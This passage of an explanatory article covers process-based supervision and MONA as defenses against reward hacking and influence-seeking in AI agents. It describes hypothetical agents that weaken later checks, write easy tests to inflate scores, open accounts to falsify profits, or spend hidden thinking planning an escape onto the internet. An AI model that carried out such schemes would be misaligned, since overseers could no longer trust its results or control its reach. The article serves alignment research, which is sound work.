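# Process-based supervision as a defense against outcome gaming and influence-seeking

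## What are the two failures, and what does rewarding the process mean?

Process-based supervision trains an artificial intelligence (AI) system on judgments of the steps it takes or proposes, instead of on the results of those steps. The judge, or overseer, may be a person, another AI model or the two working together. The more familiar method, outcome-based supervision, trains a system on the score of its final result, whatever steps led there. Several AI safety researchers have proposed process-based supervision as a defense against two failures, outcome gaming and influence-seeking. Outcome gaming, also known as reward hacking, happens when a system scores well on a measured result in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. Influence-seeking is behavior that gains or keeps resources, access or power because these help with many later aims.

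The case for the method turns on how reinforcement learning, the kind of training at issue, distributes credit among actions.

### How a late reward reaches an early action

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. The learner, called the agent, observes its current situation, called the state, and chooses an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and training adjusts the policy to make actions followed by high reward more likely. An episode is one complete run of the task, such as a game of chess. For an AI model that operates a computer, an action might be a typed command or a message, and an episode might be an entire assigned job.

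Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto (2018), in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, name trial-and-error search and delayed reward as the field's two most important distinguishing features. Delay is the awkward one. In chess the natural rewards are +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or for any position before the end. A strong opening move therefore earns nothing at the moment the agent plays it. If training is to improve the opening, some of the final +1 has to get back there. The standard device, which Sutton and Barto's chapter on Markov decision processes sets out, is the return: the sum of every reward that arrives after an action. For an action at time $t$ in an episode that ends at time $T$, the return is

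$$G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \dots + R_T.$$

Designers often also shrink distant rewards, multiplying them by a discount factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, for each step of delay. Suppose an episode has three actions and only the last one brings a reward, of 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the three actions have returns of 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so the first action gets 0.81 of credit for a reward that came two steps later. Many algorithms also credit earlier actions by using a value function, which estimates the expected return from each state. Once the agent has learned that a position in a game tends to end in a win, any move that reaches that position gains credit, then any move that leads toward that move, and so on back to the start of the game.

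Doing this accurately is a hard problem, known as the credit assignment problem. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and van Hasselt, 2023) describes it as learning an action's influence over an outcome from a finite amount of experience, usually with feedback that is noisy, delayed and contains little information about causes. A return shows that reward followed an action, but not why. So an early action that raised the final score by corrupting the measurement gets the same credit as one that raised it by doing the job. An action that obtained something generally useful, such as a password, a budget or a person's trust, gets a share of the credit for every later reward that the acquisition helped produce.

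In their reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding steps. A chess agent rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them even when that loses the game, so they want the reward to convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved." This is surely right for chess, because the rules settle who won. But in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper on one form of process-based supervision, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out that dialogue and computer use are so complex that a designer can hardly write down a reward that matches the intention. In such settings the final score is also a stand-in for what people want, so an agent might learn to raise it at the expense of what they want, just as the chess agent might capture pieces at the expense of the game.

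### Getting what can be measured

The usual reference for the two failures as a pair is *What failure looks like*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019). Christiano told a two-part story that he thought more likely than the stereotyped catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious system takes its creators by surprise.

Part one concerns measurement. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep whatever works. They can't use the same trial and error to help Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because they have no quick way to measure success. People already find measurable goals easier to pursue, and machine learning increases this advantage by letting them search through enormous numbers of strategies for any goal they can quantify.

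Christiano's example is law enforcement that aims to reduce complaints and increase people's reported sense of security. Better policing would improve both measures up to a point. Eventually, he predicted, further improvement would come from hiding information about failures, suppressing complaints, and coercing and manipulating citizens. People could notice these tricks and fix the measures for a while, but he expected the fixes to become too complex for human reasoning and to require trial and error, which would again optimize for something measurable. This could happen without anyone intending harm, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

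### Policies that seek influence

The second part of the essay starts from the fact that training tries many policies and keeps the ones that score well. Suppose one of them pursues influence for its own sake and understands its situation. Christiano argued that this policy will also score well, because good performance is a good way to obtain influence. The training score then cannot distinguish it from a policy that simply pursues the intended goal.

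His example is an automated corporation. Influence-seeking systems make themselves useful and look innocuous early on, so such a company might at first sell good services and earn money for its owners. Then one day it "may just take the money and run." Until that day, its yearly results would look the same as an honest company's.

Christiano said he did not know how often training would find such policies. He was worried because many different goals make influence worth having, while the intended goal is a narrow target. He was reassured somewhat by the fact that training makes small changes to policies that already succeed, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. But he did not expect this to hold forever, because if a more capable system still understood the goal imperfectly, making it seek slightly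 more influence would be as good a modification as making it understand the goal slightly better. Overall, he found it very plausible that influence-seeking would emerge by default.

Influence-seeking would also be hard to remove once present. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice and straightforward, seeming that way becomes the best way to gain influence. Any test meant to catch an influence-seeker works only while the testers can out-think the system they are testing.

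Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, describes a more gradual route that better fits how training assigns credit. A system takes a small power-seeking action during training, perhaps without any plan, and nobody notices. The action helps with the task, so training reinforces it, and over many rounds such actions become bolder and more skillful. Byrnes distinguishes this from the "treacherous turn," in which a system that has always behaved well suddenly seizes power to pursue a long-term aim it picked up in training. He thinks process-based supervision is aimed only at the gradual route.

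Christiano did not see a clear distinction between his two stories. It can be hard to tell from outside whether a measure has broken down completely or the system was never pursuing it. He also briefly suggested that avoiding end-to-end optimization, which means training an entire system on its final score, might help prevent influence-seeking from emerging, because people would better understand the reasoning inside the system and so have more control over it.

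### Judging a literature review step by step

Three years later, that remark had become a research program. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun (2022), is the fullest early statement of the approach. Ought was a research organization building an AI research assistant, and the main example, drawn from that work, is a person who wants to know whether iron supplements will help or hurt.

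The review they describe goes roughly like this:

1. Clarify the question. What kind of iron, what kind of supplement, what benefits, and what finding would settle the decision?
2. Search for candidate papers with the question and related terms.
3. For each study, check whether it addresses this question or a close one, and whether its participants resemble the person asking. Check that it is a randomized controlled trial or a meta-analysis of such trials, and that its risk of bias is acceptably low.
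4. Discard every study that fails any check.
5. Combine the remaining studies into a summary that explains the evidence. If none remain, relax the question and search again.

Outcome-based supervision of this task would need a final score, such as the reader's rating of the answer or the reader's health a year later. A confident, agreeable summary could raise the rating even if it was wrong, and the health result would arrive far too late and depend on much besides iron. Under process-based supervision, the overseer checks individual steps, such as whether the search terms fit the question and whether a paper really reports a randomized trial. If the system includes a badly biased study, the overseer can mark the error at the step where it occurred, without knowing how iron will eventually affect anyone's health.

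Stuhlmüller and Byun called this particular process far from great. They argued that trust can come from understanding how a system works. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and its deployment plan, rather than because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold in space. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted AI systems that people could trust on the same grounds, built from subtasks that a human can understand and supervise directly. They placed process and outcome at two ends of a spectrum and expected most real systems to fall in between.

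Ought's example of a business adviser shows the difference in timing. Outcome-based training favors decisions about trades, hiring and product launches that look good once the returns are known. Process-based training teaches the system to imitate actions that look good beforehand to a human supervisor, who has AI tools for examining them. A compromise would use predicted long-term results to choose among actions that look about equally good in advance.

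The authors also had a motive besides safety. Outcome data for decades-long forecasts or public policy are expensive or even impossible to collect, so a method that doesn't need them could make AI useful where outcome-based training cannot.

### From approval-directed agents to MONA

Stuhlmüller and Byun claimed almost no new ideas and gave most of the credit to Christiano and the researcher Jon Uesato. Christiano's contribution goes back to his 2014 essay *Approval directed agents*, which imagines a human "overseer," Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. For each possible action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give if he considered the action at length, and then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent would instead look for the action that best brings about some outcome.

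Hugh doesn't have to rate any actions, because Arthur only predicts how he would rate them. One Hugh can therefore oversee many agents, and the imagined Hugh can have assistants, powerful computers and plenty of time. Christiano also allowed him the benefit of hindsight, which Farquhar and colleagues would later rule out. Arthur acts only on what looks good to both of them, so the less capable of the two limits the quality of the decisions. But Christiano expected errors to be mild. If Hugh rated actions carelessly, Arthur would act half-heartedly, whereas a goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to pursue it at full strength and hide the problem.

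The 2014 essay describes how an agent chooses, while Ought's 2022 post is about how people build and train one. The post's safety argument was mainly about gaming. Designers cannot write down an objective such as avoiding every side effect people would dislike if they understood it, so they use proxies, which do not fully distinguish things that seem good from things that are good. Stuhlmüller and Byun argued that if compromising a sensor or corrupting an institution is the easiest way to get a high evaluation, sufficiently capable systems will eventually do it. They made more modest claims about systems that acquire hidden aims of their own. They thought this risk was lower where a model has little room for computation that people cannot inspect, and described process-based systems as helpful "on the margin."

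That August, Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, turned the idea into a training recipe in *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?* (2022). Byrnes reports that Karnofsky cited Ought's post but got the idea mainly from Christiano. Karnofsky proposed asking a system only for a plan that human readers would find sensible, and rewarding it for how the plan looks to them, not for how well it works out. He thought this "drastically reduces a major source of risk," the incentive to manipulate the environment unnoticed for higher reward. Because events in the outside world don't affect the reward, the system can manipulate only the relatively simple process of a human reading a plan and registering approval. Karnofsky listed such systems among deliberately limited ones, which are less useful and less dangerous than the most capable AI.

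Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) brings the two defenses together. It contrasts learning by trial and error with learning from an expert coach, who corrects a student's methods during practice rounds in which winning may hardly matter. It addresses gaming by saying that systems will not earn reward for success achieved in "inscrutable or pernicious ways," because the reward depends only on how effective and comprehensible their processes are. It addresses influence-seeking by saying that systems *should* not earn reward for sub-goals such as resource acquisition or deception, because humans or their proxies will give negative feedback to individual acquisitive steps.

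Protection against pernicious success follows from the source of the reward, while protection against acquisitive sub-goals, as Anthropic words it, needs an overseer who recognizes an acquisitive step and penalizes it. Anthropic presented these claims as true "at least on a conceptual level" and judged that the approach may be the most promising path to safe and transparent systems up to and somewhat beyond human-level capability.

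MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, reduces that dependence on recognition. Farquhar and colleagues train each action only on its own immediate reward, which includes the overseer's approval. Approval is a forecast of how useful the action will be, made without seeing its effects. In the three-action episode above, the first action would receive whatever the overseer thought of it at the time, instead of 0.81 from an event two steps later. MONA targets multi-step gaming, in which several steps have to work together to produce the undeserved score. Farquhar and colleagues argue that it removes training's incentive for such gaming even when the overseer cannot detect that anything is wrong.

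### The double claim

The double claim is strongest with that addition. Suppose an agent that runs a company proposes to open a bank account under its own control. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits an action with the rewards that arrive after later actions, so opening the account gains credit from every profitable deal it later makes possible. It also gains credit if the account later helps the agent falsify the figures that determine its score. Either way, training makes the agent more likely to open such accounts, even if no one notices or intends it.

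Under process-based supervision, the overseer rewards the proposal before the account exists, and later events don't change that reward. Falsified figures add nothing to it, so they don't reinforce the steps that set up the falsification. Later profits add nothing either, so training rewards the agent for gaining money and access only as much as the overseer expects them to be useful. An overseer who sees no business need for the account will score the proposal low. One who misses the danger may still approve it as sensible business, but the reward includes nothing extra for the hidden scheme. Preventing later rewards from reinforcing earlier actions would therefore remove the reward for both gaming the outcome and accumulating influence, without requiring the overseer to uncover either plan.

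## What do the different versions of process-based supervision reward?

The bank-account argument holds only if the overseer scores the proposal before anyone opens the account and training adds no later rewards to that score. Several different methods are called process-based supervision, and not all of them meet both conditions. Ought wants systems whose parts people can understand. Research on mathematical reasoning scores each line of a solution, which specifies where the scores come from but not how training uses them. Karnofsky's recipe and MONA allow long stretches of hidden thinking, but the overseer judges each proposal before it is carried out, and later events don't change its credit.

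### Parts with jobs of their own

The steps for reviewing studies of iron supplements follow a general method called factored cognition. Ought describes the basic problem as breaking a long task into short subtasks that each make sense on their own. People can then demonstrate each subtask or give feedback on it. A designer can split the task in advance. For larger tasks, the system can do the splitting as it works, because deciding how to split a task is itself a subtask that people can demonstrate and judge.

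An outcome-based system for answering questions from the web trains a single neural network to turn questions into answers. In Ought's process-based design, separate networks turn the question into search queries, pick out relevant extracts, and condense long answers into short ones. Each learns from human demonstrations or feedback on its own task, so the query-writing network isn't rewarded when the final answer pleases a reader. A compromise, which OpenAI used in WebGPT, keeps the separate networks but trains the query-writing network on ratings of the final answer. It could then learn to search for whatever leads to a pleasing answer, including sources that simply agree with the reader.

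Dividing a system into separate parts with sensible names is not enough to make it understandable. MuZero, DeepMind's system for Go, chess and shogi, has one network that represents the position, one that predicts how it will change, and one that estimates its value and the next move. But training adjusts all three networks together to raise the expected reward, so the part called a model of the game need not contain anything a person would recognize as one. Similarly, Ought expected that if someone tuned the whole of a well-designed decomposition on an overall score, the score would improve, but soon nobody could interpret the parts in isolation.

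Even in a good decomposition, each part may still be a neural network with opaque workings. Ought conceded that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent, because training shapes each layer to make the whole network work. It proposed limiting both the amount of opaque computation and the amount of uninterpretable information passed between stages. It reasoned that a model that knows a few facts people don't is less worrying than one that could hide something like a new branch of science. Ought gave no figure for how much opaque computation is too much.

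### A score for every line

In work on mathematics, a step is usually a line or short stage of the reasoning a model writes while working toward an answer. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* contrasts feedback on the final result with feedback on each step. If a ten-line solution goes wrong at line four, a person can mark line four instead of just marking the answer wrong. Developers can use many such marks to train a process reward model, which then scores the steps of new solutions.

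This definition specifies where a score comes from but not what the training algorithm does with it. If developers feed step scores into ordinary reinforcement learning, the first line's credit includes its own score, the scores of all the lines after it, and any reward for a correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues argue that this gives a model reason to follow a process that both looks good and achieves a high outcome reward. The model can still learn a strategy that nobody recognizes as bad, and the step scores may make its flaws harder to see.

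A made-up example shows how much depends on the flow of credit. An agent can begin a task in either of two ways:

| First step | Overseer's score | Total of later rewards | Credit under ordinary reinforcement learning | Credit for this step alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Does honest preparatory work | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Weakens a later check | 0.7 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 0.7 |

The overseer finds the second option slightly odd but has no idea that it weakens the check. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with no discounting, favors it anyway, because the later rewards swamp the small difference in scores. If training counts only the score of the step itself, the honest option wins. The overseer is no wiser in one case than in the other. (Had the overseer preferred the second option, cutting off the later rewards would not have helped.)

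Rohin Shah, the senior author of the MONA paper, made this distinction in the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' blog post. A reader had asked whether MONA just meant using only process-based feedback. Shah replied that refusing to pass rewards backward in time was a "semi-orthogonal axis," since developers can collect process-based feedback and still pass it backward. The paper's main experiments, described in the next section, vary only whether rewards are passed backward.

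### Think, propose, judge, act

Karnofsky's version starts from a short loop, which Byrnes reports in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*. The system thinks about what to do next, up to some time limit. Then it does it, and the loop repeats. "What to do next" can simply be more thinking, with a new prompt. Byrnes's longer account adds the parts that matter for training:

1. The system thinks in isolation. It cannot send data to the internet or talk to people, though it may read a stored copy of the internet.
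2. It proposes a step that it cannot carry out in isolation. This may be a suggestion for a person, or something a simple script could do at once, such as sending a particular email or typing a command on a server.
3. For a small fraction of proposals, the overseer stops everything and judges how reasonable the step looks, without carrying it out. To get a comparison, the overseer can rerun the thinking a few times and look at the different proposals that result.
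4. Training updates the system on that judgment and on nothing else. The update reaches only what the system did since it completed the previous step.
5. When the run continues, a person or script carries out the proposal, and the system starts thinking again with the results in front of it.

Byrnes illustrates the approach with a project to make cheaper lidar, the laser sensors that some cars use to measure distance. The system thinks, then prints a first step, such as listing the technical approaches and the cost of their materials. It thinks again and prints a smaller step, such as searching the papers and patents and grouping them by approach. If it later thinks for an hour and proposes an email to a parts supplier, and the overseer likes the draft, training strengthens the thinking that produced it. The supplier's reply can inform the next hour of thinking, but it can't change the credit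 for the email.

Isolation limits what training can reinforce. The system receives credit only for what it does while it has no opportunity to gain money, access or influence in the outside world, so training cannot reinforce acts that gain them. Under the fourth item, the algorithm treats all earlier proposals and their effects as fixed facts, and the calculation that adjusts the model goes back no further than the end of the previous step.

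Both restrictions leave the system a good deal of freedom. It can think for an hour in a way no human could follow, and the overseer doesn't need tools for reading its internal workings. When nobody is auditing, a script can carry out its proposals immediately, so in practice it can act in the world on its own.

### The objective in symbols

After the MONA paper came out, Byrnes asked whether it was the idea he had described in 2023. Shah answered, "Yes, it's the same idea," and said he was fairly sure he got it from Christiano or Christiano's blog posts, and also from Uesato. One of Shah's aims in the paper was to distinguish the idea clearly from the other methods called process supervision.

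The paper does so with two objectives. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy whose action $a_i$ at each step $i$ makes this quantity as large as possible:

$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma\,r(s_{i+1},a_{i+1})+\gamma^2 r(s_{i+2},a_{i+2})+\dots+\gamma^{T-i}r(s_T,a_T)\right].$$

Here $s_i$ is the state at step $i$, and $r(s_i,a_i)$ is the reward for taking action $a_i$ in that state. The brackets contain the rewards from every later step up to the last one, $T$, with $\gamma$ as the discount factor. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the ways the episode might continue, given the policy and the environment's probabilities of moving from one state to another.

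Myopic optimization deletes everything in the brackets, which is equivalent to setting $\gamma=0$. That alone would often produce a useless agent, because many good actions bring no immediate reward. MONA therefore puts the overseer's forecast where the later rewards used to be, so the quantity to maximize becomes

$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i).$$

The first term, $r^I$, is the instantaneous reward for the step, and the second, $r^A$, is the overseer's approval. In practice, one judgment may cover both, and designers don't need to separate them.

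Farquhar and colleagues describe the change as replacing "foresight-via-optimization" with "foresight-via-reward." A MONA agent learns to prepare for the future only where the overseer's score already takes the future into account. It can still make long plans, including ones no human would have thought of, but the overseer has to find each step promising.

Byrnes illustrates this objective with a thought experiment about an employee who cares about nothing else. The employee writes an email believing that the world will end just before they press Send, and that their boss will then read the draft at the gates of heaven and decide their fate by whether sending it *seems* like the right thing to have done. They press Send, the world doesn't end, and they start the next email with the same belief. Even a lazy or corrupt employee doesn't think this way, because they still care about future events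 such as next week's meeting.

MONA closely matches Byrnes's description but is a little looser. In his account, the only training signal is a judgment made before execution. MONA's $r^I$ can come from the environment, such as a reward for code that passes tests. Shah also suggested that, for an agent that operates a computer, the overseer could be shown the state immediately after an action, such as the page a click opened. He thought this seemed safe and would prevent a lot of silly errors. With these exceptions, a step's score can reflect that step's own effects, so the size of a step matters a lot.

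Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response that it could react to. A step can therefore include long private thinking but not an exchange of messages with a supplier. One turn of dialogue or one request to a web server is a natural size. They advise making steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and safely smaller than any unit of work in which the agent could do unacceptable damage. For a weak agent that clicks through websites, Shah thought a step could still contain perhaps a hundred clicks or similar actions.

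### Looking M steps ahead

Designers don't have to choose between counting all later rewards and counting none. The paper also gives an objective with an adjustable horizon, $M$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r^I(s_i,a_i)+\gamma\,r^I(s_{i+1},a_{i+1})+\dots+\gamma^{M}r^I(s_{i+M},a_{i+M})\right]+r^A(s_{i+M+1},a_{i+M+1}).$$

The current action now gets credit for instantaneous rewards over a limited number of steps, and approval of the step after those stands in for everything later. The indices are slightly off, because setting $M=0$ leaves one instantaneous reward but takes the approval from the following step. Ending both terms at $i+M-1$ would fix this and make $M=1$ the same as MONA, which matches how the paper numbers the horizons in its experiments.

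Unlike a discount factor, a horizon has a sharp cutoff. Nearby rewards keep most of their weight, and rewards beyond the cutoff add nothing directly to the credit. Under discounting, a reward far in the future can still matter if it is large enough.

Rewards beyond the horizon can still affect an action indirectly. Suppose the horizon covers two steps. The reward at step four helps shape the agent's third action in training, and the second action gets credit for the reward that the third action brings in at step three. The reward at step four therefore affects the second action by changing the third. Farquhar and colleagues call these dynamics hard to predict, but they expect them to be more benign than straightforward optimization over the whole episode.

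An agent with a longer horizon is usually more capable and has more scope for multi-step gaming. But even capability doesn't always increase with the horizon. In one small constructed decision problem, an agent with a one-step horizon earns a total of 91, the best possible, while an agent with a two-step horizon earns −91. The option that looks best immediately is also best in the long run, but looking one step further ahead leads the agent away from it.

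### Six ways to construct approval

All of this assumes that approval is a forecast. If the overseer waits to see what happens and then calls the result "approval," training again rewards the agent for later outcomes. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues exclude several methods that generate step scores automatically. Approval could still come from a hand-written rule, human ratings, or another AI model that looks for signs of careful reasoning. It could also come from a prediction market or an entire research project, since training can wait for a slow answer. The agent may explain its proposal first, although this makes it easier to game the judgment within a single step.

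The paper lists six constructions, roughly from safest to least safe. We can compare them using the earlier example of an agent that runs a company and tries to open a bank account. Suppose the account would help the agent falsify profit figures later, and the manager who oversees the agent doesn't suspect this.

1. The manager imagines finishing the work herself and asks whether the account would help. She wouldn't falsify the figures, so the scheme adds nothing to the score. This is among the safest constructions and also the most restrictive, because she can approve only of plans that she could complete.
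2. The manager estimates how useful the account will be if the *agent* carries on, without seeing what it goes on to do. She can now approve of plans she could recognize as good but not execute. The scheme still adds nothing, since she doesn't foresee it. Farquhar and colleagues expect this construction to be the right one in many cases and used it in their main experiments.
3. The manager delegates the forecast to someone better at forecasting, such as a research team or the traders in a prediction market. They may realize that the account will lead to high reported profits and say so without mentioning why. Her approval then rewards the scheme even though she never understood it.
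4. The manager finishes the work in a realistic simulator, or even in the real company, and bases her approval on the profit she achieves. The scheme pays only if she completes it herself by accident. But the agent now has a reason to nudge her toward doing so.
5. The agent finishes the work in the simulator, and the manager bases her approval on the simulated profit. It can carry out the whole scheme there, unless the simulator happens to lack something the scheme needs. With a perfect simulator the incentives are much like those of ordinary reinforcement learning.
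6. The agent finishes the work in the real company. The manager waits for the reported profit and performs the same calculation that ordinary reinforcement learning would. The scheme pays in full, and MONA offers no benefit at all.

The versions become less safe down this list because fewer people have to understand a strategy before it can earn approval. In the first two constructions, the overseer has to understand why the action would help. With delegation, only the forecaster has to. In the simulations nobody does, because approval depends on a measured result instead of an explanation, and the agent could game such results to begin with. The paper's test of a similar arrangement supports this. Gaming reappeared when a separate model with fixed weights completed the episode and its result served as approval.

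The MONA paper left the whole range for others to map. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) made a small start in a grid game where an agent can block a camera and collect a reward twice. Heath replaced perfect approval with two simple learned classifiers. One estimated the chance that an action belonged to the intended behavior, the other estimated the chance that it belonged to gaming, and the difference between them served as approval. The best run showed no gaming, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval.

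That is weak evidence for the safety of learned approval. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to game anything. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Someone also has to label examples of gaming before a classifier can learn to recognize it, and MONA is meant for cases where nobody can label them. So far, the order of the six constructions rests mainly on the argument about incentives.

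### "Almost a shell game"

Byrnes objected that although the printed steps in the lidar project look like a process, each one is the *outcome* of a black box, meaning a computation whose workings nobody can see. Hidden thinking produces both the list of technical approaches and the plan to search the patents. He wrote that it is "almost a shell game" to call this "process-based," a term that suggests an overseer can see how the system works.

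He made the same complaint by saying that this confuses a plan with a hope. The plan is what people do when they train and run the system, and the hope is that the printed steps describe everything important that is going on. A system might instead spend its first stretch of thinking on how to escape onto the internet, and then print a plea for help to whoever reads the output.

Byrnes first assumed that the method must implicitly limit how much hidden thinking a system does. He concluded that this was wrong for Karnofsky's version, though perhaps right for Ought's. Under Karnofsky's definition, a system could brainstorm for five hours with no human able to see any of it and then propose an email. This would still count as process-based supervision, as long as the system had no internet access or human contact during those hours.

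The complaint seems correct as a description. It also applies to step scores in mathematics, since each written line comes from computation that the overseer doesn't see. Ought's version avoids it only to the extent that the parts are small. But the argument about credit doesn't depend on seeing how the system thinks. MONA is, in effect, outcome-based training within a single step, where the outcome is a proposal that the overseer can inspect before it affects anything else. MONA can't provide the kind of trust that Ought illustrated with the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers trusted because they understood its parts. An overseer can judge that an email is sensible without having that kind of understanding of the five-hour brainstorm that produced it.

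| Version | What the overseer judges | What stays unseen | Where the training signal goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition into understandable parts | How well each part does its own job | Computation inside each part, which designers try to keep small | To that part only, with no credit for the system's overall score |
| Step scores inside ordinary reinforcement learning | Each step of written reasoning, often alongside a reward for the final answer | Computation behind each written step | To the step itself and to the earlier steps that led to it |
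| Karnofsky's recipe and MONA | Each proposed step, by a forecast of its usefulness | All the thinking since the previous step, possibly hours of it | Only to the thinking and action within that step |

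## Does rewarding steps remove the incentive to game outcomes?

Rewarding steps can remove the incentive for gaming that needs several steps, provided that the credit for each step stays within that step. Farquhar and colleagues define multi-step gaming as following an undesired strategy that still earns a high total reward, where at least two of the steps were necessary together but insufficient separately. MONA does not discourage single-step gaming, in which one undesired action earns a high reward on its own.

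For multi-step gaming, the argument goes like this:

1. Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely when the action receives more credit.
2. In multi-step gaming, an early step sets up an undeserved reward that arrives only after a later step.
3. Myopic optimization credits the early step with its own immediate reward, including the overseer's approval, and with nothing else.
4. The overseer decides on that approval without seeing what the step leads to, and doesn't raise it on account of the undeserved reward.
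5. Therefore the undeserved reward does not make the early step more likely.

The premise about approval is the one most likely to fail, but it is less demanding than it looks. It holds if the overseer notices the scheme and marks the step down. It also holds if she notices nothing, because she can't raise a score because of a reward she doesn't expect. It fails if she correctly predicts a high final score and rewards the step for it without asking how the score will come about, as could happen with the prediction market in the bank-account example.

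The conclusion also doesn't guarantee that the agent will never game anything over several steps. A set-up step might earn approval for some innocent reason. The last step of the scheme then brings the undeserved reward immediately, so myopic training reinforces it. Farquhar and colleagues say this prevents a straightforward proof that myopic optimization rules out a whole class of gaming. They still consider an agent that stumbles on a scheme much less dangerous than one whose training searches for schemes, because long schemes that look good but do harm are hard to find by chance.

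So MONA replaces one problem with another that its designers, Farquhar and colleagues, think is easier. They assume that people can judge a single action more easily than a long series of actions, and that single-step gaming usually does less harm. A long plan can begin by tampering with the sensors or evaluations that people will later rely on, and it can lead into situations that no human has experienced. A single action gives fewer opportunities for either, and designers can keep steps small enough to limit the damage. These reasons seem good for small steps but get weaker as steps grow. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that very long or consequential single steps are also very hard to evaluate.

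### Thorough tests and easy tests

Suppose an agent has to write tests for a computer program and then write the program itself. The overseer scores the tests right away. Later the agent earns a second reward, which depends on how well its program does on those same tests. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

| The agent writes | Reward now | Reward later | Credit under ordinary reinforcement learning | Credit under myopic optimization |
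|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Easy tests | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning without discounting favors the easy tests by 1.8 to 1.4, while myopic optimization favors the thorough ones by 0.9 to 0.8. As with the weakened check in the previous section, the overseer doesn't have to recognize the scheme.

Instead of removing later rewards altogether, a designer could discount them. Thorough tests then win if $0.9+0.5\gamma$ is greater than $0.8+\gamma$, which requires a discount factor below 0.2. At that rate a reward four steps away keeps less than a five-hundredth of its value, so the training is nearly myopic anyway. According to a survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all training frameworks used by language model developers set the discount factor to 1, so a reward at the end of an episode counts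 in full at the beginning.

The other option is to multiply the overseer's score by a weight $w$ so that it counts for more. Thorough tests then win when $0.9w+0.5$ is greater than $0.8w+1.0$, which means $w$ has to be above 5. We can calculate this threshold only because we invented the numbers. A scheme with a bigger payoff would need a bigger weight, and a designer who doesn't know about the scheme can't tell how big. Under myopic optimization the weight makes no difference, since $0.9w$ is greater than $0.8w$ for any positive $w$.

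*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) derives a condition on how total step rewards must rank actions so that the best behavior under those rewards is also best for the final outcome. Designers would want to meet this condition when the outcome measures the right thing. But if the agent can get the best measured outcome by writing easy tests, step rewards that meet the condition will also favor easy tests.

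This depends on the overseer preferring thorough tests. If she rated easy and thorough tests both at 0.9, myopic training would remove the incentive to write easy tests but wouldn't create one to write thorough tests. The agent would probably keep doing whatever it tended to do before.

### What the agent still has reason to influence

Farquhar and colleagues state the argument about credit as a theorem using causal influence diagrams, in which each decision, state and reward is a node and arrows show what affects what. The rewards that count toward the agent's objective are called utility nodes. An agent has a control incentive on a node if it could achieve higher utility by controlling that node directly. Tom Everitt and colleagues had earlier proved that a diagram allows a control incentive on a node exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that node, to a utility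 node.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, such a path runs from the action $a_i$ to every later reward $r_j$:

$$a_i \rightarrow s_i \rightarrow s_{i+1} \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow s_j \rightarrow r_j.$$

The agent therefore has a control incentive on all the states $s_i,\dots,s_T$ and all the rewards $r_i,\dots,r_T$. (Here $s_i$ has to mean the state that the action produces. In the objectives given earlier, it meant the state in which the agent chose the action.)

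Under MONA, the only paths from the action $a_i$ to a utility node run through $s_i$ to the immediate reward $r_i^I$ and the approval $r_i^A$. The agent therefore has a control incentive on $s_i$, $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$, and on no later node. Its action still affects $s_{i+1}$ and everything after it, but the later rewards aren't utility nodes for this decision, and no arrow leads from them to a utility node.

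The agent that writes tests therefore has reason to influence the tests and the overseer's opinion of them, but not its program's later score. It also has no reason to win her favor for next time, because future approvals are outside its objective too. But it does have an incentive to make her think well of the tests now, whether or not they deserve it, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge.

The theorem describes what the training objective rewards, but it doesn't establish that a trained network will be indifferent to the future. The diagram treats each decision separately, whereas in practice one network makes all of them, and what it learns at one step could carry over to another. For instance, a network rewarded for passing tests might learn to favor tests that are easy to pass. The theorem can't rule this out, so it takes experiments to find out whether it happens.

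The theorem also depends on there being no arrow from later states back to the approval. An overseer who waits to see what happens before giving approval adds that arrow. A path then runs from $a_i$ through the later states to $r_i^A$, so by the same test the agent again has reason to control those states.

### An agent that writes its own tests

Farquhar and colleagues, who presented their experiments at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, compared ordinary reinforcement learning with MONA in three settings designed to make gaming possible and easy to recognize. Both methods used the same rewards for the same steps. In the two settings with language models, the code for MONA cut each recorded two-step episode into two one-step episodes before running the usual training update. Any difference in behavior therefore comes from whether earlier steps get credit for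 later rewards. The agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning gamed even though they also received a score for each step.

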